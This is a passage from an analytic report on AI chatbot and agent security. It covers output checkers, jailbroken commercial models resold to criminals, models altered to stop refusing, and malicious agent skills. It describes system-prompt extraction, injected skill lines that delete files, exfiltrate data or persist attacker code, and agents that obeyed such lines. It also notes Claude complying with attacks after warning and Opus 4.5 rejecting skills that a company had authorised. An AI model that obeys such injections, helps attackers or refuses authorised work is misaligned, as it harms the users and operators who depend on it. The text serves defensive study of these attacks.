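El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. In the copy, the server sent customers whatever the model wrote. A filter outside the model could block any reply that looked like a tool result, whatever the customer had asked. El Yadini's conclusion seems too strong, though, because the filter might miss the same details in plain sentences. A company can also have its tools return only the fields a customer may see, so that the model has no others to disclose.

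### Permission checks for money and accounts

Refunds, discounts and account changes are easier to protect than information, because a model cannot carry them out just by writing to the customer. It has to send a request to another program, which can reject it.

Suppose a customer convinces a shop's chatbot that she is a regional manager and that the shop owes her $400. The chatbot sends her order number and the amount to the refund program. The program looks up the order, finds that she paid $60 and that the return period has ended, and rejects the request. Her story has no effect because the program doesn't receive the conversation. For cases that need judgement, such as goodwill payments, the shop can set a limit and send anything above it to a member of staff.

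The program must get its facts from the login and the order database, though, not from the model. If it relies on the model to report whether a customer is verified, the customer only has to persuade the model that she is.

Meta, the owner of Instagram, lacked such a check in 2026. Attackers used its AI support system to obtain password reset links for accounts they did not own, and Meta confirmed that they had potentially compromised 20,225 accounts, according to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026). Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, describes hackers repeatedly tricking the chatbot. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, traces the breach to a failure to verify email addresses during the reset.

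The missing verification is the more useful explanation for anyone building such a system. If the software had sent links only to the address on file, the chatbot could have agreed to every request without handing over an account. The attack worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, another check outside the model, which requires a second proof of identity.

### Tone, advice and promises

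A separate program that controls refunds cannot prevent the harm a customer-service chatbot does through words alone. It could not have stopped DPD's chatbot from swearing, and by the time it blocks a refund, the chatbot may already have promised the customer one.

A chatbot's promise can bind the company that deploys it. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Moffatt, about a policy that did not exist, and the airline refused to honour it. Moffatt sued and won. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held that it was part of the company's website (University of Sydney, 2026). PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like policy.

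Moffatt had not tried to trick anyone. A believable mistake made to an honest customer is probably a greater legal risk than an offer to sell a car for one dollar, because the customer has good reason to rely on it. A business can reduce that risk by having software insert prices and policy wording from an approved text, although this makes the chatbot stiffer. The business cannot write every acceptable reply in advance, however, and a database cannot be used to determine whether a sentence is rude or amounts to medical advice. The reply itself has to be checked against the company's rules, and a second language model often does this.

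### A second model as checker

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models a finished conversation between a user and a chatbot, together with a written policy, and asked them to list every rule the conversation had broken. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies have about 16 rules that the model can apply separately. The next have about 29, including exceptions and extra conditions. The hardest have about 33 and use an invented set of concepts, so the model cannot rely on what it learned in training.

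The table gives the share of cases in which the list was exactly right, for a leading general model and for an open-weight model that OpenAI made to check content against policies.

| Checker and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
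| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact match is a strict standard, since one wrong verdict makes the whole list count as wrong. If a checker judges each of *n* rules correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gets the full list right with probability *a*ⁿ. GPT-5.5's scores of 54.0% on 16 rules and 35.3% on 29 rules then both correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule. By this rough estimate, the longer policy explains most of the drop between those two levels. The invented concepts did make each verdict harder, with accuracy per rule falling to about 94%.

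A business that is only deciding whether to send a reply does not need the full list, so it may get better results than the table suggests. But some errors would matter in customer service. The models often matched keywords without checking who had said what, and could treat a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied as its own. A checker that does this might block a reply that mentions a refund only to decline it. GPT-5.5 also refused to assess 7.9% of the cases when given whole policies, and Zhang and colleagues excluded those cases from the scores.

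Checking one rule at a time greatly helped the specialised model on policies with exceptions, partly because the researchers supplied each rule with the context it depended on. The method is expensive because a company with 30 rules would need 30 checks for every reply. The policies covered subjects such as fraud, privacy and defamation rather than returns and baggage, and nobody in the conversations was trying to fool the checker. A customer who can talk a chatbot out of its rules may also be able to phrase a request so that the reply gets past the checker.

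## Versions sold or shared as unrestricted

Some builders advertise chatbots with no rules at all. Some of them put a jailbreak in the hidden system prompt of a commercial model, such as Grok or Claude, and resell access under another name. Others alter an open-weight model so that it seldom refuses, then upload it for anyone to download. Customers may not know which kind of model they are getting. A model's provider can cut off a reseller's access, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

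### Commercial models under another name

Criminals were advertising chatbots as unrestricted within five months of ChatGPT's release. For *Malla* (short for "malicious LLM applications"), Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground marketplaces and forums up to October 2023. They found 14 paid services that offered to write malware, phishing emails or scam websites. They also found 198 publicly accessible chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT that did at least one of these things when asked. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots.

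The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services and examined their code, web pages and network traffic. Two ran on GPT-3.5 and two on older OpenAI models. Two others, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreak prompts. EscapeGPT's traffic contained a reference to GPT-3.5, and DarkGPT claimed to use an OpenAI model, but neither clue was conclusive. The researchers traced FreedomGPT to an altered version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

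Prices ranged from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month, with most subscriptions at roughly $65 to $120. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT did best at malicious code, producing programs that compiled and that VirusTotal did not flag. WolfGPT wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter. Most of the services were poor at making phishing websites.

The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and forum users complained of similar treatment. WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Yet Simonovich (2025) recounts in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* that its makers had shut it down on 8 August, after a journalist identified one of them. The income shows demand for such a chatbot, but not that buyers received one that worked.

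The original WormGPT used GPT-J, a small open model from 2021. Other sellers then took over the name. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two chatbots advertised as WormGPT, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. He prompted both until their replies revealed their system prompts. The later one's replies named Grok as its underlying model, and Simonovich concluded that its seller was using xAI's API with a jailbreak in the system prompt. The earlier one's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as the standard Mixtral model, made by the French company Mistral, and its replies contained technical details that matched Mixtral.

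The evidence for Mixtral is stronger than the evidence for Grok, because a chatbot's own statement about which model it runs on is unreliable. Mixtral is an open-weight model, so the seller using it may have been running a downloaded copy, possibly with further training. The seller using Grok later added a rule against revealing the system prompt, but Simonovich still obtained the new prompt. Criminal builders seem to have as much trouble keeping their system prompts secret as the makers of custom GPTs.

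In July 2026 Cato described a more ambitious product built on a much stronger model. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, traces it to a Russian-speaking seller called Trim, who first posted advice on jailbreaking Claude on a cybercrime forum in March. Maor dates the post to 13 March, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March. On 21 June Trim introduced AI Pentest Checker, a platform that automates penetration testing, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Professional testers do this with the owner's permission, but Trim was advertising to criminals.

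The platform combined 14 conventional scanning tools with two models. Claude Opus 4.8 handled the most serious vulnerabilities, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote reports on how to exploit them. Trim had bought a key to Claude's API from an unauthorised reseller for $4.

Trim also said that the instructions given to Claude came from a leaked system prompt for Claude Fable 5. Maor considers the leak very significant, because an attacker who knows the exact wording of the rules can look for ways around them. This probably overstates the leak's importance, since Anthropic has published the default system prompts for its own apps since 2024, and Claude's refusals depend on its training as well as the prompt.

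It is unclear how well the platform worked, because the description comes from Trim's own advertising. He was still offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for business partners, so he may not have had any paying customers.

The customer doesn't have to override the provider's safety rules because the builder has already done so, as with the custom GPT that contained the DAN persona.

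### What the provider can still do

A resold commercial model runs on the provider's machines or on those of a company the provider supplies. The provider can therefore look for suspicious use, ban accounts, train the model to resist a known jailbreak, or withdraw the model. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working, although OpenAI was probably not targeting them. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked, including FreedomGPT, which used an open-weight model that OpenAI could not retire.

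Bans tend to come late. Anthropic (2025) reported disrupting a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack victims' networks. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* describes another case, in which Claude warned a user about malicious intent but then complied, running thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating an outside security company's findings. If a replacement key costs $4, a ban may not delay a determined reseller for long.

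Developers who patch jailbreaks have to decide which ones matter most. Some allow only minor misbehaviour, while others give access to a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic has proposed a framework for rating their severity, partly so that companies and governments can discuss a particular jailbreak in the same terms.

### Altered models on public hubs

Changing an open-weight model's weights can make it less likely to refuse requests. People who do this usually upload the result to Hugging Face, a public hub for AI models, under a label such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

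The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It separates 3,471 original altered models from 8,164 compressed copies that other people made so the models would run on ordinary computers. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for telltale words in the names, tags and descriptions of models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched by tracing how models and training data derive from one another. The three studies' totals differ mainly because they counted different things.

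| Source | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 11,598 | Any model without effective safeguards, including unaltered ones; about three-quarters are compressed copies |
| Sokhansanj, September 2025 | 8,608 | Pages matching words such as "uncensored", but also "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs, March 2026 | 12,360 | Altered originals, compressed copies, merged models and 178 malicious datasets |

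WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that the number of models labelled "abliterated" grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026. One reason is that a simple tool released in late 2025 automated the process. According to 10a Labs, people produced about 89 original altered models a month before the tool's release and about 338 a month afterwards.

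Most of the altered models come from a few families. In the count by 10a Labs, 57% derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Meta's Llama makes up about half of the Western group and Alibaba's Qwen four-fifths of the Chinese group, so each accounts for roughly 30% of the total. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models among the people altering them.

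Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, though Hugging Face gave no figure for about a tenth of the models. The number of users may be smaller, since the same person may download a model again for each new machine. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads. The study by Lin and colleagues includes the original Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million. Mistral released that model without safeguards, so nobody had removed any.

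Companies sell altered models too. Venice.ai commissioned one from a well-known hobbyist and offers it alongside mainstream models such as Claude. In August 2026 Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched an altered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, advertising AI that "doesn't say no" (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*).

### Changes in refusal and ability

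Sokhansanj tested whether these models' labels are accurate by putting 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models answered 80.0% of the requests at least in part, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. Model size made no clear difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters answered as often as far larger ones.

Some of the 20 altered models did not come from the five unaltered ones, so part of the gap may reflect differences between model families. Lin and colleagues compared altered models directly with the models they came from. They sampled 12 models made by each of two methods and asked them 55 harmful questions. The share of replies without a refusal rose from 20.6% to 77.6% with one method and from 12.5% to 68.0% with the other. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which would miss an evasive answer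 that contained none of them. Even so, both studies found a large effect, and in both the altered models still refused some requests.

The effect of alteration on general ability is less clear. In Sokhansanj's test, 2.6% of the altered models' replies were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unaltered models produced neither. He concludes that removing the safeguards does not require giving up capability. But he did not run a benchmark of general ability, and a model can write fluent answers while getting worse at mathematics or programming. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point warned in 2026 that alteration can measurably reduce performance and that its effects on the largest models are uncertain.

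### Why no system instruction binds the owner

People who run an altered model on their own computers write the system message themselves or leave it empty. In the formal version of the instruction hierarchy, this means the provider's message excludes no responses, and the owner can make the set of acceptable responses as large as they like.

The provider also cannot filter or log requests, because they do not pass through its server. Nor can it patch a jailbreak for all users at once, as it can with a commercial model, because it cannot update copies stored on other people's computers.

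An altered model can still follow a system prompt, and builders rely on this. 10a Labs describes hacking tools whose makers took an existing altered model and added a system prompt, an interface and connections to other software. A builder could also tell the same model to be polite and discuss only gardening. Customers might be unable to override that instruction, but the builder could delete it at any time.

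Unlike people who download an altered model, customers who rent one still depend on a company that can restrict their use. Venice.ai, for example, sells access through its own API, so it can add rules or refuse service in place of the model's original developer.

### Hub rules and licences

Hugging Face's content policy forbids material that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Users who upload anything that could be used to generate child sexual abuse or pro-terrorist material must first take steps to reduce that risk. The company can remove content and suspend accounts.

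These rules are easiest to apply to a model that its maker advertises for crime. A general model that seldom refuses could generate malicious code, but so could many ordinary programming models. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face acted on user reports instead of checking models before publication. Only 16.5% of the models in their collection carried the company's warning that they were not for all audiences. Stokel-Walker (November 2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while thousands of other altered models remained.

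Removing an original model has little effect once other people have copied it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, often under different accounts, and some models had also spread to other hubs. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, but three accounts had made 52% of the copies. A hub that wanted to reduce the supply would achieve more by acting against those three accounts than by pursuing hundreds of producers. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, though 10a Labs reports that copies still circulate.

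Licences can forbid harmful uses, but the software does not enforce those terms, so a model's maker would have to discover a breach and take the operator to court. Lin and colleagues identified 98 open models without safeguards used in 52 web applications, and judged that at least a quarter of the models were being used in breach of their licences.

A provider has more influence before it releases the weights. It can test what the model would do without its safeguards, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to WYSU, early research suggests that filtering out text about making biological weapons reduces how often a model gives harmful information on the subject. But some of the same knowledge is useful in medicine and research.

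### The dispute over unrestricted models

Security researchers have reason to want a model that does not refuse, since they need to write and study attacks to stop them. Police might use one to simulate a terrorist plot. Writers want violent or sexual fiction, and demand for this is far larger than for hacking. In Lin and colleagues' collection, 3,446 models were described as suitable for adult role-play and 2,369 for adult stories, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Lin and colleagues listed all of these as malicious functions, but adult fiction is legal in many countries.

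Others object to letting a provider decide what is acceptable. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" makes these decisions and that the result is a stifling intellectual climate. Sokhansanj's test gives the objection some force, because he based part of his list of unsafe requests on Chinese regulations. The list includes a poem in praise of Tibetan independence and a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. A model that agrees to write these gets a higher score for unsafe behaviour, although many people would say it was behaving properly.

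Providers can meet some of the demand for unrestricted models without giving up control. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to vetted users, according to The Hacker News' *AI Safety* (2026). This arrangement could suit an established security company, but it doesn't help people who distrust the provider, because the provider does the vetting. Weidmann argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will "lock in power structures forever".

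The first argument against these models is that people already use them to do harm. 10a Labs used a language model, without human checks, to classify 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used altered models. It labelled 411 of them, or 25%, explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. NPR reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, was more worried that some altered models cheerfully encouraged violent plans, which he thought could push an isolated person further towards violence.

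Nobody knows how common such uses are, because the models run on private computers. Wright (2026) argues in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that fears about open-weight models have at least as much to do with competition among American AI companies as with safety.

How much harm altered models add depends on what criminals could do without them. The attackers in the Talos logs got help from ordinary commercial tools by claiming permission. Many crimes therefore don't require an altered model. Trim knew of an open-weight model with its restraints removed, and had recommended it to others for requests that Claude refused. He still built his platform around Claude, presumably because it was more capable, and accepted the risk that Anthropic would cut him off. But the estimate NPR cited in May 2026 put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so criminals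 willing to wait can get similar abilities without that risk.

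## Skills and plugins for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model set up to run programs, edit files and act through a user's accounts as well as answer questions. Builders customise agents with skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out one kind of task. OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which can contain skills, connections to other software, or both.

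OpenAI proposed workspace agents as a successor to custom GPTs before it proposed plugins. It launched these shared agents for organisations in April 2026 and promised an easy way to convert GPTs into them. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) calls them "an evolution of GPTs". In September the company directed builders to plugins instead. Organisations can still use workspace agents, which run on OpenAI's servers and can, for example, collect a team's figures every Friday and write the weekly report.

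The plugins of 2026 have only their name in common with the ChatGPT plugins of 2023. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that ChatGPT plugins could only send predefined types of request to their developer's server. They ran no code on the user's machine, and OpenAI reviewed each one before publication. Making a plugin required programming, and few developers made one. OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024. Anyone who can write clear prose can write a skill, but Li and colleagues argue that skills lack most of the protections ChatGPT plugins had.

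### How an agent loads a skill

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also accepts packages of skills made for Claude into its directory, so one skill can reach the users of competing agents.

Every skill folder contains a text file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description, followed by the full instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference material. Li and colleagues give the example of a skill for extracting text and tables from PDF files.

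When a session starts, the software gives the model the name and description of each installed skill. The full instructions stay on disk, so a user can install many skills without filling up the model's context. If the user then asks for the figures in a PDF invoice, for example, the model matches the request to the description of the PDF skill and opens its instructions, which direct it to run a script from the same folder. The software runs the script and returns the output as text, which the model uses to answer. The model can read the script before it runs, but the format doesn't require it to.

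A custom GPT has one builder, but an agent with ten skills may have ten, none of whom knows what the others have written. The model reads all ten skill descriptions in every session, even if the user needs only one or none.

The agent can also do far more damage than a custom GPT. According to Li and colleagues, the same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API but can run with all of the user's privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code has since gained optional settings that restrict access to files and the network. A skill's potential for harm therefore depends on where it runs as well as on what its author wrote.

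### Public registries and company catalogues

Many builders publish skills in public GitHub repositories, and registries gather them into searchable lists. One of the largest registries is SkillsMP. Liu, Wang and colleagues found 15,082 skills there in December 2025 (*Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026). Guo, Jia and colleagues later put the number at over 1.6 million, and counted more than 64,000 skills on ClawHub, a registry associated with the personal assistant OpenClaw (*MalSkillBench*, 2026).

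The major registries do not require a security review before publication, though some now display the results of automated checks. For example, ClawHub's *Chatgpt Apps* page rates a skill for building and deploying apps as consistent with its stated purpose, but advises users to check how the skill handles passwords and public access.

Organisations can also keep their own catalogues. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, an administrator can import a list of plugins from a GitHub repository and update it daily. The administrator can also install a plugin for everyone, so employees may be using instructions they never chose. If the list is updated daily, whoever controls the repository can change those instructions within a day.

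### How OpenAI reviews and restricts plugins

OpenAI checks public plugins more thoroughly than it checked custom GPTs. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, developers must verify their identity and the plugin must pass automated scans before a review team considers it. If the plugin connects to an outside server, developers must also supply a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not. If the server requires a login, they must also provide a test account.

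OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid descriptions that try to override the platform's instructions, conceal what a plugin does or steer the model away from competing plugins. The rule about competitors addresses a problem that barely existed with custom GPTs, because a user normally opened one GPT at a time.

Developers must submit a new package when they change a skill's text. Changes to an outside server go live once they pass automated checks, and OpenAI rescans these servers every day. The scans examine how the server describes its tools, so a server could presumably start returning different content without changing those descriptions.

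Organisations can add their own restrictions. In Enterprise workspaces, members can use plugins by default, but they cannot upload them or create ones that connect to outside servers unless an administrator allows it. A plugin can only reach data that the user's connected account is permitted to see. Builders of workspace agents can require them to ask before sending an email or editing a spreadsheet, and administrators can suspend an agent.

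When someone uploads a skill, ChatGPT scans it and may mark it "Needs Review" or "Blocked". OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* warns that this scan does not replace the organisation's own review. Some public plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which covers quality, reliability and usefulness but does not replace a security check.

OpenAI's *Skills* gives stricter advice to companies that build products on its API. It recommends that developers inspect each skill themselves and not let consumers choose freely from an open catalogue. People who run agents on their own computers choose from such a catalogue whenever they install something from a public registry.

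### Faults in published skills

Liu and colleagues made the first large survey of published skills. They collected 42,447 from SkillsMP and another registry, skills.rest, about two months after Anthropic introduced the format. After removing duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and listings whose repositories no longer existed, they examined the remaining 31,132 with a program that combined fixed rules with a language model.

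The program found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills. The most common kinds were data exfiltration (sending data to outsiders), found in 13.3% of skills, and privilege escalation (gaining more access than the skill's purpose requires), found in 11.8%. The other two categories, prompt injection and risks from outside code, were less common. The odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for skills with instructions alone.

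To check the program, the researchers compared its verdicts with 200 skills they had labelled by hand. Of the skills it flagged, 86.7% were truly vulnerable, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, its two kinds of error nearly cancel out:

26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%.

The larger uncertainty is what "vulnerability" means, since the term here covers carelessness as well as malice. For example, a skill counted as vulnerable if it installed other software without specifying an exact version, because someone could later tamper with that software. In a smaller sample that the researchers sorted by purpose, about two-thirds of the skills for security testing had a vulnerability, but such tools need to do things that look like attacks. Only 5.2% of all skills contained patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested bad intent, and they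 did not confirm that intent case by case.

Guo and colleagues cite a lower figure for confirmed attacks. A scan by the security company Snyk found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or about 1.9%. The two studies covered different registries, but the figures of 26% and 2% differ mostly because the first also counts skills that are careless but not malicious. A careless skill can still harm its user if someone else exploits it.

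### Malicious skills in use

In December 2025 researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated a malicious skill that appeared to make animated images but also downloaded and ran ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files. The user had approved the skill once, and the agent did not ask again before downloading the ransomware.

Criminals soon did the same on a large scale. In February 2026 the Chinese security group Antiy CERT documented 1,184 malicious skills that attackers had disguised as legitimate tools and uploaded to ClawHub. Li and colleagues also describe a campaign in July that collected passwords and access keys from developers' computers and from the servers that build their software. It reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

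Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, including some that had been removed, which they recovered from the edit history of repositories. Of the 703, 86.3% offered an ordinary service but required the user or agent to first install another program, which was the malware. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills. However, whenever the researchers found a malicious skill, they searched for others by the same account, which would have made the problem look more concentrated than it is.

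Only 12 of the 703 skills attacked the agent's own instructions. One changed the agent's settings so that every later session would fetch code from the attacker, even if the user never opened the skill again. Another tried to rewrite the agent's purpose and have it collect other agents' system prompts. A third opened with a supposed system override that forbade the agent to explain what it was doing. Most of the criminals used skills to spread conventional malware and had little need to override a system prompt.

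### What scanners catch

Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 more malicious skills to test scanners on a wider range of attacks. They used an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen because ordinary models refused to write most of them. An agent then ran each skill in an isolated environment while software recorded its actions, and the researchers kept only the skills whose attacks they could confirm.

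Attacks in code passed this check 94.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% for attacks written only as instructions. The second figure overstates the attackers' success, because the researchers also kept skills whose malicious instructions the agent had noticed and refused.

The full benchmark contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones from ClawHub that the researchers presumed harmless. The table shows the results for five of the 12 detector configurations they tested.

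| Detector | Malicious skills caught | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |

The scanners that catch most attacks also raise many false alarms, and this matters more in a real registry, where most skills are harmless. If 200 of 10,000 skills were malicious, close to the rate in Snyk's count, Sentry's scanner would catch about 197 but also flag some 2,300 harmless skills, so only about one alarm in 13 would be correct. VirusTotal would raise around 53 alarms, most of them correct, but miss more than 150 malicious skills.

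The ranking also depends on which attacks the test includes. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills from ClawHub, because it recognises known malware and nearly all of those skills delivered some. Attacks written in prose contained much less for it to recognise. AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate fell from 99.2% for attacks in code to 74.8% for attacks in instructions. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest detector also "collapses" on attacks in instructions, but in the paper's results Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of them.

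Some security warnings are hard to dismiss as false alarms. Tessl, a directory that displays security ratings, shows a "Critical" warning from Snyk on a documentation skill from OpenAI's repository. The skills.sh page *openai-docs* (2026) gives Snyk's reason for flagging a skill of the same name in another user's repository. The skill's instructions direct the agent to retry a failed installation with "escalated permissions" before asking the user to do anything. The skill's author may have wanted to spare users a tedious step, but an attacker might write the same instruction.

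### The Skill-Inject experiment

In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents obey a malicious line in an otherwise legitimate skill. They took 23 skills for work such as editing documents, managing email and training models, and wrote 71 injections for them. Thirty were "obvious" injections, which no agent should carry out, such as deleting all the user's files or sending phishing emails to every contact. The other 41 were "contextual" and could be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. One of these told the agent to back up every edited presentation to a central server.

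The paper describes 76 obvious and 126 contextual test cases, each combining an injection with an ordinary user request, but its results come from slightly larger sets of 82 and 139. In each case, an agent worked on the request in an isolated environment. A separate language model then inspected the agent's output, files and command log to determine whether the agent had completed the user's task, the attacker's task, or both.

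The researchers ran the contextual cases with no policy on the action, with a company policy that authorised it (for instance, by approving backups to that server), and with a policy that forbade it. The table shows how often each agent carried out the injected line.

| Model | Obvious | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, authorised | Contextual, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not reported | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
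| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not reported | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reported | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% |
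| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |

Even the best agents sometimes carried out obvious attacks, perhaps partly because these injections were obvious only in their effects. The ransomware attack, for example, appeared in a list of good programming habits as a procedure for keeping data secure. Haiku's low rates may partly reflect limited ability, as it completed only 65% of the users' tasks in the runs without a policy. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 each completed 96%, so caution did not have to make an agent less useful.

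Forbidding the action helped ten of the 11 models. The drop was largest for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 59.7% to 25.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly more likely to obey. However, the policies required some interpretation. The one for the backup case prohibited transfers to "unapproved destinations" without naming the server, so an agent that uploaded the file may have assumed that the skill's server was approved. The researchers also had to put the policy for OpenAI's agents in a project file instead of the system prompt, which makes comparisons between providers less reliable.

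A perfect agent would follow the suspicious instruction every time it was authorised and never when it was forbidden, a difference of 100 percentage points. The largest difference in the table is 29.5 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Opus 4.5 obeyed less often with permission than without it. In one explanation it called the company's policy malicious content, apparently because the policy fitted the instruction so well. This was a mistake under the benchmark's rules, but an attacker could also write a reassuring policy. However, Opus also distrusted text in its system prompt, where a real administrator would put such a policy.

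Attackers can raise these success rates. When the researchers moved the payload from the written instructions to a script, the rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. In many cases, the agent ran the script without looking at it. Adding a sentence to the skill's description also raised success rates. Under a policy that forbade the action, the average across three models rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, nearly as high as with no policy.

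Attackers can also try several versions of a skill on the same commercial agents their victims use and publish only one that works. The researchers placed 36 obvious injections at five points in a skill file, and for five of the eight models, more than 60% of the injections worked in at least one position. Providers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date, but a criminal could attack a particular agent harder than the researchers did.

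Schmotz and colleagues also asked models to screen skills before use. The models recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills and only 4% to 35% of those with injections. But when a policy authorised the injected action, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 still rejected every skill. Such screening catches many injections but also blocks some instructions that a company wants its agents to follow.

### Why the source of a line does not settle it

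Two people might install the same presentation skill, which contains an instruction to upload backups to a company's server. If one of them works for that company, the upload protects her work. If the other is a freelancer with a client's confidential file, the upload leaks it. The instruction has the same author, file and rank in both cases, so a rule based only on rank must treat them the same way.

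If skills rank high, the freelancer's agent leaks the file. If the agent ignores every instruction in a skill, the skill is useless to both people. An intermediate rank helps only when a higher-ranking instruction conflicts with the upload instruction, and the freelancer may never have thought to forbid uploads to a server he had not heard of. The stock-cube recommendation hidden in a recipe page posed the same problem.

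Ordinary defences against prompt injection are also weaker for skills, because many train a model to ignore instructions in web pages and other data, where instructions seldom belong. A skill consists of instructions, so the agent has to separate good ones from bad ones. It needs to know who owns the server, what is in the file and what the user has permission to share. The skill's text cannot reliably supply any of those facts.

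### How much authority a skill should have

Providers treat skills differently. Anthropic loads the names and descriptions of skills into the system prompt, and Li and colleagues describe an active skill's instructions as having the authority of an operator, the equivalent of a builder. OpenAI's API puts the names and descriptions in the user's part of the context, and OpenAI states that a skill's instructions have the same priority as other user instructions.

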